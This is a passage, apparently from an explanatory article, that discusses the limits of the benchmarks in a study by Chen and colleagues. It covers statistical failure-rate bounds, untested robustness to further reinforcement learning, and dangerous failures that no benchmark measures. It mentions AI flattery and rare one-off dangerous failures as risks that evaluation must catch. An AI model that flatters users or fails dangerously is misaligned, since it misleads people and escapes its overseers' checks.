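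The study's benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. If a model passed all 200, the rule used earlier for gene-cloning experiments would show only that its failure rate on similar questions was probably below 1.5 per cent. That limit is useful for a fault like occasional flattery, but not for a failure that might need to happen only once. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training that OpenAI's safety cases are meant to cover. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, because they are rare or haven't yet appeared in weaker models, and the agents would have no score to improve.
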